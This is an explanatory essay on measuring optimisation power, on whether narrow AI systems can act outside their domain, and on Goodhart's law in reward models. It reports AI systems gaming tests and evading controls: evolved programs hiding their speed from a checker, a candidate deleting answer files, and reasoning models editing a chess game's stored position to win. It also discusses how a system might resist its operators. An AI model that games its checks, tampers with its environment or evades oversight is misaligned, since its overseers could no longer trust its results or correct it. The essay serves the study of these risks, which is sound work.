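The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the factor by which the optimiser makes outcome x more or less likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outcomes the optimiser produces. If the optimiser changes nothing, every factor is 1 and the divergence is 0.

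Suppose someone wants a fair coin to land heads. If they can make it do so every time, the KL divergence from the fair coin's distribution is 1 bit. If they manage it 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. By Yudkowsky's measure, heads scores 1 bit and tails 0, so the 90% coin averages 0.9 bits. A fair coin that nobody has interfered with still averages 0.5 bits.

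KL divergence scores don't go up through luck in this way, but they also ignore which outcomes are better. A clumsy cheat who wants heads but always gets tails also scores 1 bit. KL divergence measures how much a process changes the probabilities of outcomes, whereas Yudkowsky's measure is based on how high the outcome ranks.

Best-of-n sampling is a simple optimiser for which both measures have exact formulas. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the one with the highest rating. The base distribution is what the model would produce if it wrote a single answer. The KL divergence, here with natural logarithms, is

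KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives n·u^(n−1), the factor by which selection changes the chance of an answer at rank u. The KL divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over best-of-n answers. For those answers, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

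The formula assumes that no two answers tie. If the model always writes the same answer, selection changes nothing and the divergence is 0 for any n.

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits after dividing by ln 2.

Yudkowsky's measure uses the share of ordinary answers at least as good as the chosen one, which is 1 − u. When the chosen answer is the best of n, −ln(1 − u) averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 16, this is 3.38 nats, or about 4.9 bits.

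| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 3.01 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 10.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.49 | 20.76 |

The two results for n = 16 lie on either side of log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Picking the best of 16 can make any particular answer at most 16 times as likely, so the KL divergence can't exceed 4 bits. It is lower because most answers fall well short of a 16-fold increase. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and answers below about the 83rd percentile become less likely.

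Yudkowsky's measure has no such ceiling. About 1.6% of the time, the 16 answers include one that is better than 99.9% of ordinary answers. That answer scores at least 10 bits, even though sampling 16 times makes such an answer at most 16 times as likely. These high scores raise the average above 4 bits.

In the later rows of the table, the gap between the two measures settles at about 2.3 bits, and each doubling of n adds about one bit to both. For large n, both therefore show about the same gain from sampling more, but a statement that a system applies "4 bits of optimisation" is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

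### Objections to counting bits

Both measures depend on the base distribution, and people can reasonably disagree about which one to use. Random legal moves would very rarely match a decent club player's chess, but a grandmaster's moves would usually be better. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people judge machines against a baseline of human common sense, so a program that does something very hard for a snail but obvious to a person looks stupid to them.

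It may also be unclear what would happen without the optimiser. If a company switched off its trading program, it might stop trading, hire a trader or buy another program. Each possibility gives a different base distribution, and so a different score for the same profit. One commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post argues that finding the right base distribution is nearly the whole problem, because it requires knowing what makes some outcomes harder to reach than others, which is close to what the measure was meant to show.

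The same comment imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but if every possible world counts equally, whoever presses the first gets an enormous score. A base distribution helps, because if a person pressing at random would hit each button half the time, the best possible world has a default probability of one half and scores just 1 bit. This seems the right score for the person, but it leaves out whatever wired up the button, which did most of the optimising.

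In an example from Yudkowsky with the same structure, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows how it is set. Setting it correctly takes one bit. This seems to conflict with his claim in *Optimization* that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future could do humanity neither much good nor much harm. The claim is plausible if the world contains no such switches, but people build machines so that small actions have large effects. An early comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that wealth and power also let people achieve things that were unlikely in advance. A high score might therefore reflect a system's resources more than its skill.

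Another objection is that bits don't measure how much better an outcome is. *How to measure optimisation power* says that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A comment there shows how this can happen. Suppose that solutions have values between 0 and 1 and that half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach that half, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

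A ranking is also awkward to use over time. A system that runs for a year passes through many states, some better than others. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that with ranks alone, one can pick out a particular state, such as the worst or the middle one, but there is no principled way to add them up. If the score comes from the worst state, the best system is the one that avoids bad states.

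### Attempts to include the size of the gain

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to build a measure that reflects how good outcomes are. They suggest that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Such a measure requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average number.

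An agent's utilities have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the optimisation power either. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that an earlier measure by Alex Altair, based on how fast utility rises, did not meet this requirement.

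Their own repair measures utility upwards from the worst outcome. The score is −log₂ of the share of expected utility, under the base distribution, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. This solves the problem of units, but the score now depends on the worst outcome in the list, even if that outcome can't happen.

If three outcomes are worth 0, 5 and 10, and each is equally likely by default, the best contributes 10 of the 15 units, so reaching it scores 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible disaster worth −1,000 raises that score to 1.58 bits. The three outcomes are now measured from the disaster, which makes them worth 1,000, 1,005 and 1,010, so the best contributes only about a third of the total.

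MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that an impossible disaster can make the score arbitrarily low. In this example, the disaster raises the score almost to log₂ 3, the value Yudkowsky's measure would give, so the differences in utility now barely affect the score. They are still right to reject the repair, because adding an impossible outcome should not change the score.

Another approach uses John Wentworth's idea of turning the utility function into a probability distribution, in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. In the most economical code for that distribution, likelier outcomes have shorter descriptions, and each extra unit of utility saves one bit. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average length of the description. However, the number of bits saved depends on the scale of the utility function, so if it were used as the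 measure, multiplying all the utilities by ten would give ten times the optimisation power for the same behaviour.

Another way to measure an optimiser's strength uses KL divergence. The measure is the smallest change to the base distribution that would have produced an expected utility at least as high as the process achieved. It doesn't depend on the units chosen for utility, and it doesn't count change that doesn't help the goal. Its drawback is that it applies only to whole distributions, so it can't score a single outcome.

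One reply to MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel is that no repair may be needed, because optimisation is only about moving up an order of outcomes. On this view, how much better one outcome is than another matters only to an agent that has to choose between gambles. Natural selection, for example, never has to compare a safe option with a risky one. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it leaves the safety question open, because anyone worried about harm needs to know how bad the outcomes are as well as how unlikely they were.

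### Searching, steering and being shaped

All these measures are based on a system's results, but many arguments about dangerous optimisers are about what happens inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.

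Their example of something that fails this test is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. They say much the same of neural networks that classify images. Training optimises the network to make few errors, but the network does not in general run a search.

Training, however, is itself a search through possible settings of a network's weights, and it may settle on a network that plans by predicting the results of various actions and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective is whatever training happened to produce, which may differ from the objective the developers trained it on.

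Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants mostly follow fixed responses that evolution selected, while people plan, often for things other than having children. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, but they see it as some proof that a search process can produce a planner with goals of its own.

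Because this definition depends on a system's internal structure, two systems can behave identically in every test even though only one is an optimiser. They may still differ in a new situation, where the optimiser can find a new way to reach its objective by searching, while the other system can only apply the responses it already has.

Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe goal. They assume that internal search is enough to make a system do this, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

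Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) distinguishes solving an optimisation problem from steering the environment, two meanings that people often confuse. A program that finds the cheapest delivery schedule satisfying a list of constraints solves an optimisation problem, but it doesn't steer the environment unless someone acts on its output. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward can come to steer its surroundings in a consistent direction without running an optimisation algorithm internally.

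Skalse thinks some arguments in AI safety move from one meaning to the other without justification. He quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines search software that looks for better ways to run its own search and finds a plan to acquire more computers and get rid of people who might interrupt it. Skalse accepts that such software might be extremely good at searching, but sees no reason why this alone would make it steer the world. He compares a computer that solves such scheduling problems very fast with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off, and the first might well be the better solver.

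Several replies to Skalse dispute how sharp the distinction is. One objection is that every real program is a physical process, so even a pure solver affects its surroundings, for instance by using electricity. The answer given is that affecting the environment is different from systematically pushing it towards a particular state. Another objection is harder to dismiss: a solver may not turn itself into something that steers, but training could change a network that solved problems early on into one that later acts on the world. Skalse's distinction is therefore useful for describing a finished system, but less useful as a guarantee about what further training will produce.

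### Four ways to be weak

An optimiser can be weak in at least four ways:

- **Weak in result:** it reaches outcomes that were fairly likely anyway, so it scores few bits.
- **Weak in efficiency:** it needs a lot of time, computation, material or practice to get its results.
- **Weak in range:** it works in only a few domains, or only one.
- **Weak in effort:** it does little searching, or stops early, perhaps because its makers designed it that way.

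Five familiar optimisers come out very differently.

| | Result | Efficiency | Range | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Modest but reliable | High | One room's temperature | Almost none |
| Natural selection | Very strong | Very poor | Very wide | Enormous |
| Chess engine | Very strong at chess | Depends on the resource | One game | Large, but adjustable |
| Random sampler with a filter | About one more bit per doubling of samples | Poor | As wide as the sampler and filter allow | Set by the number of samples |
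| Language model answering in one pass | Often strong, depending on the base distribution | High per answer, much lower if training counts | Wide | Small |

A thermostat steers its surroundings without searching. If a room's temperature would otherwise be equally likely to fall anywhere in a 32-degree range, keeping it within one particular degree takes 5 bits. The thermostat does this with only a sensor and a switch, so it is very efficient, and more computing power would hardly improve it. Whether it counts as an optimiser is partly a matter of taste. It meets the outside test because it reliably pushes the temperature towards a target, but by Hubinger and colleagues' definition it is more like the bottle cap.

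Natural selection is broad but inefficient. It can act on anything that affects reproduction, and it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems. It has to test variants on real organisms, in vast numbers and over billions of years. Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards because engineers use far less time and material, even though they still can't build a butterfly. The example also shows that inefficiency doesn't limit what a process can eventually achieve, given enough time.

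A random sampler with a filter is the same process as best-of-n sampling. Its results improve slowly, since each extra bit requires twice as many samples, and their quality depends heavily on the source of the samples. If the sampler types random letters, even the best of a million pages will be gibberish. If it draws on a good language model, the first page may already be excellent, and picking the best of 16 moves the output only 2.65 bits from what the model would ordinarily write. This process is weak in result when measured from the language model, but random letters would almost never produce the same output. The small number of bits is therefore reassuring only if one already trusts the model's ordinary answers.

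A language model that answers in one pass writes its reply from start to finish without comparing drafts. It does little visible search, and nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the network searched internally. It uses much less computation than a model that tries many approaches before answering. But its training was a huge search, and much of what that search found is now in the weights.

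An optimiser can get strong results with little effort at the time of use, because the effort may have been made in advance. AlphaZero, for example, searches ahead from each position during training, and the training process then adjusts its network to favour the moves that the search preferred. Later the network can suggest in one step a move that once took a long search to find.

Some of these weaknesses are much easier to remove than others. Users can increase a chess engine's effort by giving it more time per move, and faster or cheaper chips make up for poor efficiency without changes to the program. But extending a system's range usually takes new training or a connection to other programs.

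One can therefore infer little about a system's safety from its being called a weak optimiser without knowing which weakness is meant and how long it will last. A chess engine is among the strongest optimisers people have built when judged by its results in chess, but one of the weakest in the range of things it can do. Doubling its thinking time improves its chess without letting it play anything else.

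## Whether a narrow system can act outside its domain

Nobody worries that Stockfish will stop its users from closing it, although it plays chess far better than they do. The reasoning behind this confidence has three premises:

1. To resist its operators on purpose, a system must select a plan for doing so.
2. A system can select only plans that its model and its actions can express.
3. A narrow system's model and actions express nothing about operators, hardware or money.

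If all three are true, a narrow system will not resist its operators on purpose, however strong it is in its domain. It might still do harm without planning to.

### The argument applied to chess

Stockfish plans by comparing the positions that different sequences of chess moves lead to. A position includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and a few details such as the right to castle, but not whether the computer is plugged in. No sequence of moves can therefore score higher for keeping it plugged in. More computing power only lets Stockfish consider longer sequences of chess moves.

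In this case the limits on the model matter more than the limits on the actions. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the choice of one carries about 5 bits of information. Forty moves carry about 200 bits, enough to encode about 40 letters. Stockfish's moves could therefore convey a threat or an offer to someone who knew the code. They never do, because nothing in the program's model connects a move with a reader. A system whose model included its operators could send them messages this way, even if it could output only chess moves.

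The AI researcher Stuart Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a fixed objective is suitable only where people can specify everything they care about within the machine's scope of action. They can do this in Go. The game has about 10^170 positions, but none contains a person, and people care only about who wins. Once AI systems leave artificial environments such as the simulated Go board, Russell thinks people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine might then take preemptive steps to make sure it achieves the objective they did state.

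### Evading control without a plan

The first premise is about deliberate resistance, but a system can get around a control without choosing to. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers who run evolution on computers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In these experiments, the computer makes many variants of a program or design, copies the more successful ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

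One of these researchers, Charles Ofria, was studying small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

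Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal ones, but copying speeds still rose. The programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main population. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

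These programs had no model of Ofria or his test. His deletions selected for fast mutants that hid their speed, because they removed every one that showed it. The first premise still holds, since none of the programs resisted on purpose, but the argument is now less reassuring. It rules out scheming but not controls that stop working unnoticed, which an operator also wants to rule out.

Looking inside a system for a hostile goal may not help either. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell points out that for two popular kinds of agent trained by reward, the reward shapes their behaviour during training, but the finished agent contains no representation of its objective.

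### When the physical world does the scoring

The second premise sounds true by definition. In practice it can be hard to know what a system's actions are able to express, as Paul Layzell discovered when he tried to evolve an electronic circuit. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe the experiment. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but he supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. A computer proposed patterns of connections, set the switches, measured the real circuit's output and bred new patterns from those with the best scores. The score was

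fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is 25,000 cycles per second, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady frequency. If a circuit's average frequency was 60 cycles per second or less, its score was only a. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was noise, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate and evolution needed something to start from.

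Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, though some of these stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The search covered the board, the switches and the radio waves in the room, as well as the arrangements of ten transistors that Layzell thought he was searching.

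This process contained no model of radio and didn't need one, because it tested each circuit in the real world and kept whatever scored well. The second premise therefore needs correcting, since only a system that chooses by consulting a model is limited to what the model can express. A search that tests its candidates in the world can select anything that affects the score.

Bird and Layzell explain that the radio could not have evolved in an ordinary simulation, because whoever writes a simulation has to specify how each influence from the environment affects the circuit, and includes only those they consider relevant. Nobody would have included the computers across the room. Simulation does limit what a search can exploit, but the search can still exploit mistakes in the simulation's code.

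Lehman and colleagues give several examples of such mistakes. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once got nearly perfect solutions. These solutions applied forces so large that the stored value overflowed and sometimes became zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Another team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got one with all the atoms at a single point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the search then found another physically impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

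Those errors produced useless answers but stayed inside the simulators, whereas a case closer to the chess engine had effects outside the game. Students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row competition on an infinitely large board. One entrant was a neural network trained by evolution, and its output format allowed moves at enormous distances. The network evolved to make an immediate move very far away, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The network's inputs and outputs concerned only the board, yet it won through an effect on its opponents' computers.

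Stockfish could not discover this trick during a game, because it scores moves on its internal board, where crashing an opponent does not raise the score. Its developers could introduce it by accident if they kept whichever version won the most games against rival programs, since a version that happened to trigger a bug in those programs would look like an improvement. The finished engine would then have a habit that affected things outside chess, even though its model still contained only chess positions.

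These anecdotes don't show how often such exploits happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 from about 90 submissions for a collection of surprising results. Reassuringly, each exploit raised the score as soon as it appeared. Escaping from its operators would probably take a system many steps that don't raise the score until the last one succeeds, and blind search is very bad at finding such sequences. A planner can find them, but only if its model includes the operators.

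### Domains that contain people, machines or money

The third premise is true of chess because chess contains no operators, hardware or money. Other narrow domains contain at least one of these.

A trading program's domain includes money, prices that depend on what other traders do, and possibly something like an off switch. Suppose the program's owner halts it for the day whenever its recorded losses pass a limit, and its training included such halts. Trading earns profit and being halted earns none, so training will favour strategies that stay clear of the limit. The owner wants this if the program does it by taking fewer risks. But if the record covers only completed trades, the program can also avoid a halt by holding losing shares. It would then be evading a safety control, even though it doesn't model the control as belonging to a person.

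A system built to persuade has people in its domain. 80,000 Hours' introduction to the interview describes Russell's view that video recommendation algorithms have learned to increase viewing time by changing what users believe. On this account, users with strong political opinions are easier to predict, so an algorithm that makes people more extreme can choose videos they are more likely to watch. The introduction cites no experiment to support this. The mechanism also requires training that rewards the algorithm for later viewing, because an algorithm rewarded only for the next click would gain nothing from changing a user over several months, except by accident. Even with such training, the algorithm would be steering its users rather than its operators. A system that persuades people through conversation is closer to being able to resist its operators, because the techniques that work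 on customers may also work on an employee trying to switch it off.

Network security has the most direct overlap. A program that looks for ways to enter computers and stay there must represent machines, passwords, running processes and monitoring software, and the computer it runs on is another such machine. The program could express a plan for keeping itself running even if it could not write a poem or plan a holiday. The third premise therefore offers no protection here, and whether the program would select that plan depends on what its goal rewards.

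A system with a narrow task can also have a broad range of actions. A program that generates images can only return an image, but a program that returns code can do whatever the code does once someone runs it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in automatic program repair that scored evolving programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring software then gave every candidate a perfect score. The task was only to fix bugs, but the candidates ran on a real computer with permission to delete files.

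Training can also make a model broader than its task seems to require. A chess program trained to find the best move gains nothing from knowing about people. One trained to predict a human player's next move does better if it represents how strong the player is and what mistakes players of that strength tend to make. If it has access to the clock, it also does better by representing how people play when they are short of time. This second program has begun to model people, even though the board and the legal moves are the same.

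Training can also produce a narrower skill than intended. In another of Lehman and colleagues' examples, researchers wanted simulated animals to learn which foods were poisonous. The researchers always alternated food and poison, and the animals evolved to eat every other item while ignoring most of what they sensed. Training favours whatever raises the score most easily, which may be broader or narrower than the skill the designers had in mind. Developers therefore can't infer what a model has learned from the name of its task.

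### A general system at the chessboard

A general system can approach chess very differently from a narrow one. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against Stockfish and gave them a command line on the computer running the game. The models could play by entering moves, but they could also read and change files, including the one that stored the current position.

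OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the chess game in 37% of runs and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length, tried only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work. In a typical success, the model replaced the stored position with one in which Stockfish was hopelessly behind, and Stockfish resigned.

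The instruction was to win, and it did not forbid changing files, so the behaviour is weak evidence that the models wanted to defy people. The models are also old, so the rates are a poor guide to how current ones behave. The experiment is better evidence about what each kind of system can represent and do. Stockfish was much stronger at chess than the language models, but it could not represent or edit a file. It also could not detect the tampering, because the altered position was legal and Stockfish scored it like any other. The language models had the same narrow goal as Stockfish, but they could also represent and act on the computer that held the game.

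### Do hard tasks force general planning?

Stockfish can beat every human at chess but cannot make plans about anything else. Some AI safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, doubt that systems built for the tasks people most want done will be limited in this way. Suppose developers train systems to find and deliver a cure for cancer, and keep training until one succeeds. The work will run into obstacles that nobody can fully list in advance, such as failed experiments, missing supplies and reluctant hospitals. To succeed, a system must be good at noticing obstacles of all kinds, working out their causes and finding ways around them. An operator who wants to stop the project is another obstacle. On this argument, any system good enough for the task could also form a plan for resisting its operators.

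Some people who are hopeful about such training have a similar idea. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes an essay by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton. They suggest that rewarding a system for a single measurable quantity might be enough to make it broadly capable, because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complex environment.

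Sceptics reply that the argument proves too much, because it keeps the same form if "cure cancer" is replaced with "beat a grandmaster at chess". A general planner like Omohundro's chess robot might well choose bribery or poison over a good opening, but chess programs beat grandmasters without evaluating either option. Whether a narrow system could do a task depends on whether the task needs a powerful general planner, not on what such a planner would do with it. The argument may apply to taking over a country but not to chess, and nobody has shown where between them it starts to apply.

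The difficulty of a task alone doesn't seem to determine whether a system that can do it could also act outside its domain. Proving a famous mathematical conjecture is very hard, but the problem is isolated from the rest of the world, and people or programs can check a proof without acting on it. Whether making a billion dollars requires general planning may depend on the method. A program that trades shares extremely well might do it without such planning. Making the same money by selling a new product would involve predicting competitors, customers and staff, and a system that can outwit competitors has much of the ability it would need to outwit its owners.

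The evidence so far fits both sides. AlphaFold 3 replaces slow laboratory work but cannot plan an experiment, which suggests that parts of a hard scientific project can be separated from the rest. But people still choose the proteins, run the trials and deal with the hospitals, so they still do the general planning. General language models have solved open problems in mathematics, which shows that a general system can do such work but not whether a narrow one could.

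Human experience is also a poor guide to the threshold. People need persistence and broad judgement to make scientific discoveries, but they also need years of concentration to play chess well, and a chess program doesn't. Evolution shaped people much more for surviving and living in groups than for abstract reasoning. AI systems could turn out to be better at science than at gaining power, in which case the first ones able to do important research might still be poor at resisting control. This hope is reasonable but about as speculative as the opposing claim.

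### Strong optimisers with a provable limit

If narrowness protects people by limiting what a system can affect, it would help to be able to prove that limit. The research group Dovetail has proposed this as a research programme. Its *Domain-limited optimization* hypothesises that developers could safely build optimisers that are arbitrarily strong within a small part of the possible states of the world, with their effects confined to that part. Dovetail compares this with electricity. The energy in a power line could do great damage elsewhere, but engineers understand the system well enough to know that it will stay in the wires.

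The evolved radio shows a weakness in the comparison with electrical insulation. The computers in Layzell's laboratory gave off faint radio waves that nobody had reason to worry about, and the search produced a circuit that used them. Unlike electricity, a search that tests candidates in the physical world favours those that exploit a gap in its insulation if doing so raises their score. The insulation therefore has to withstand this selection as well as ordinary wear.

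A definition is also harder to write than it may seem. One could try to use KL divergence, which measures how much an optimiser changes the probabilities of outcomes. Let p be the distribution of everything outside the domain when the optimiser is off, and q the distribution when it is on. The optimiser is domain-limited if

KL(q‖p) ≤ ε

for some small number ε, while its effects inside the domain can be as large as it likes. But the limit would have to be extremely small. Even with ε at a hundredth of a bit, the optimiser could raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to nearly one in a thousand. A limit of zero would make the system useless, since people run an optimiser in order to use its results. A chess engine that helps someone prepare for a tournament changes who wins the prize money. A workable definition has to permit the effects that people want from the output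 and exclude the others, which is a large part of the original problem.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* limits what the agent has reason to do instead of what it can represent. The agent works with a human operator in a closed room and selects actions only to maximise its reward for the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves, and until then the agent cannot affect the outside world. By the time it could, it has already received all of the episode's reward, so it has nothing to gain from outside influence. The paper argues that this would hold even if the agent became omniscient and saw how to seize control of its reward. This proposal is more precise than Dovetail's, but it depends on the room actually being closed, including to channels its builders have not thought of.

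Dovetail also suggests that some limits may be only temporary. A metastable system stays in one condition for a long time but can eventually leave it, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. That time can be extremely long, so a temporary limit might be good enough, but Dovetail notes that metastability is not well understood.

So far Dovetail has offered no theorem or experiment to support its hypothesis. A theory would have to include a way to identify the domain of a neural network whose model nobody can read, and show that the limit holds both during and after training. Chess engines are a poor test because the rules of the game already make their limits clear. A network security program would be a much better test because its developers would have to show that a system skilled at breaking into computers could not act on the computer running it.

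## How harder search makes a flawed goal more dangerous

Limiting a system's domain protects only what lies outside that domain. Inside it, safety depends on what the system aims for and how hard it searches. A chess program aims for exactly what its developers want, but most systems have a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for the real one. A company that wants helpful answers, for example, may train a model to get high ratings. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The amount of damage depends on the errors in the measure.

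### Two kinds of error

Suppose an optimiser picks answers by a score U, which is the answer's true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X

Suppose also that V and X are independent, and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chosen answer has a score of u, its value and its error add up to u. Because the two have the same distribution, neither tends to be the larger part, so on average each makes up half:

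E[V | U = u] = u/2

An optimiser that takes the best of 16 answers gets an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The score overstates the true value by more and more, but the answers keep improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a more general version. If value and error are normal with different variances, the share of the score that reflects true value is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). When the error has three times the variance of the value, only a quarter of a high score reflects true value.

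Errors behave differently if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose that every error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x², while true value is still normally distributed. A true value above 10 then occurs less than once in 10^23 answers, but an error above 10 occurs once in a hundred. Nearly every score above 10 therefore comes from a large error.

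| Answers with a score above | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With these heavy-tailed errors, a little selection helps, but too much eliminates the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens whenever value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with the value. They also prove that when the error has a very light tail, harder selection raises the expected true value without limit, as long as the true value itself has no upper limit.

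Even in the heavy-tailed case, extreme selection is no worse than picking at random. It would do harm only if getting a high score reduced true value, for example because effort spent on impressing the scorer was taken from the task. The independence assumption rules this out, but Kwa and colleagues accept that the assumption probably fails in practice.

Heavy tails also undermine a common precaution. When developers train a language model for high scores, they often penalise its KL divergence from the original model, to keep it close to behaviour they have already seen. In the example above, errors of a million or more occur once in 10^12 answers. A model that produced them once in 100,000 answers would raise its average score by at least 10, but this could add less than 0.0002 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty would barely increase.

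Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two small, openly available reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings of text found some, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only 0.03. This is reassuring for those two models, but rewards from other sources may have worse errors.

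### Measured curves

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from Gao and colleagues. Collecting human preferences is expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion weights, the gold model, and treated its scores as the true value of each answer. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

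They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases gold scores rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's scores kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, measured in nats, these curves fitted well:

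Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The coefficient α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the best-of-n curve is 1 − 0.5d, so true reward peaks at d = 2, where the gain is 1, and the gain returns to zero at d = 4. By the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, the peak comes from choosing among about 150 answers and the return to zero from choosing among about 24 million. Choosing among more than that would give worse results than taking the first answer.

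With the same two coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would not peak until d is about 20. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer, because Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for each method. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the strength of different optimisation methods.

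Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. True value fell, rather than just rising more slowly than the score, so independent normal errors cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimised answers had become unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

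Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one, which counts against the idea that ability alone makes a flawed goal worse. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its scorer. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. They measured true value using GPT-4's judgements, which are themselves a proxy.

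Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the limit on KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

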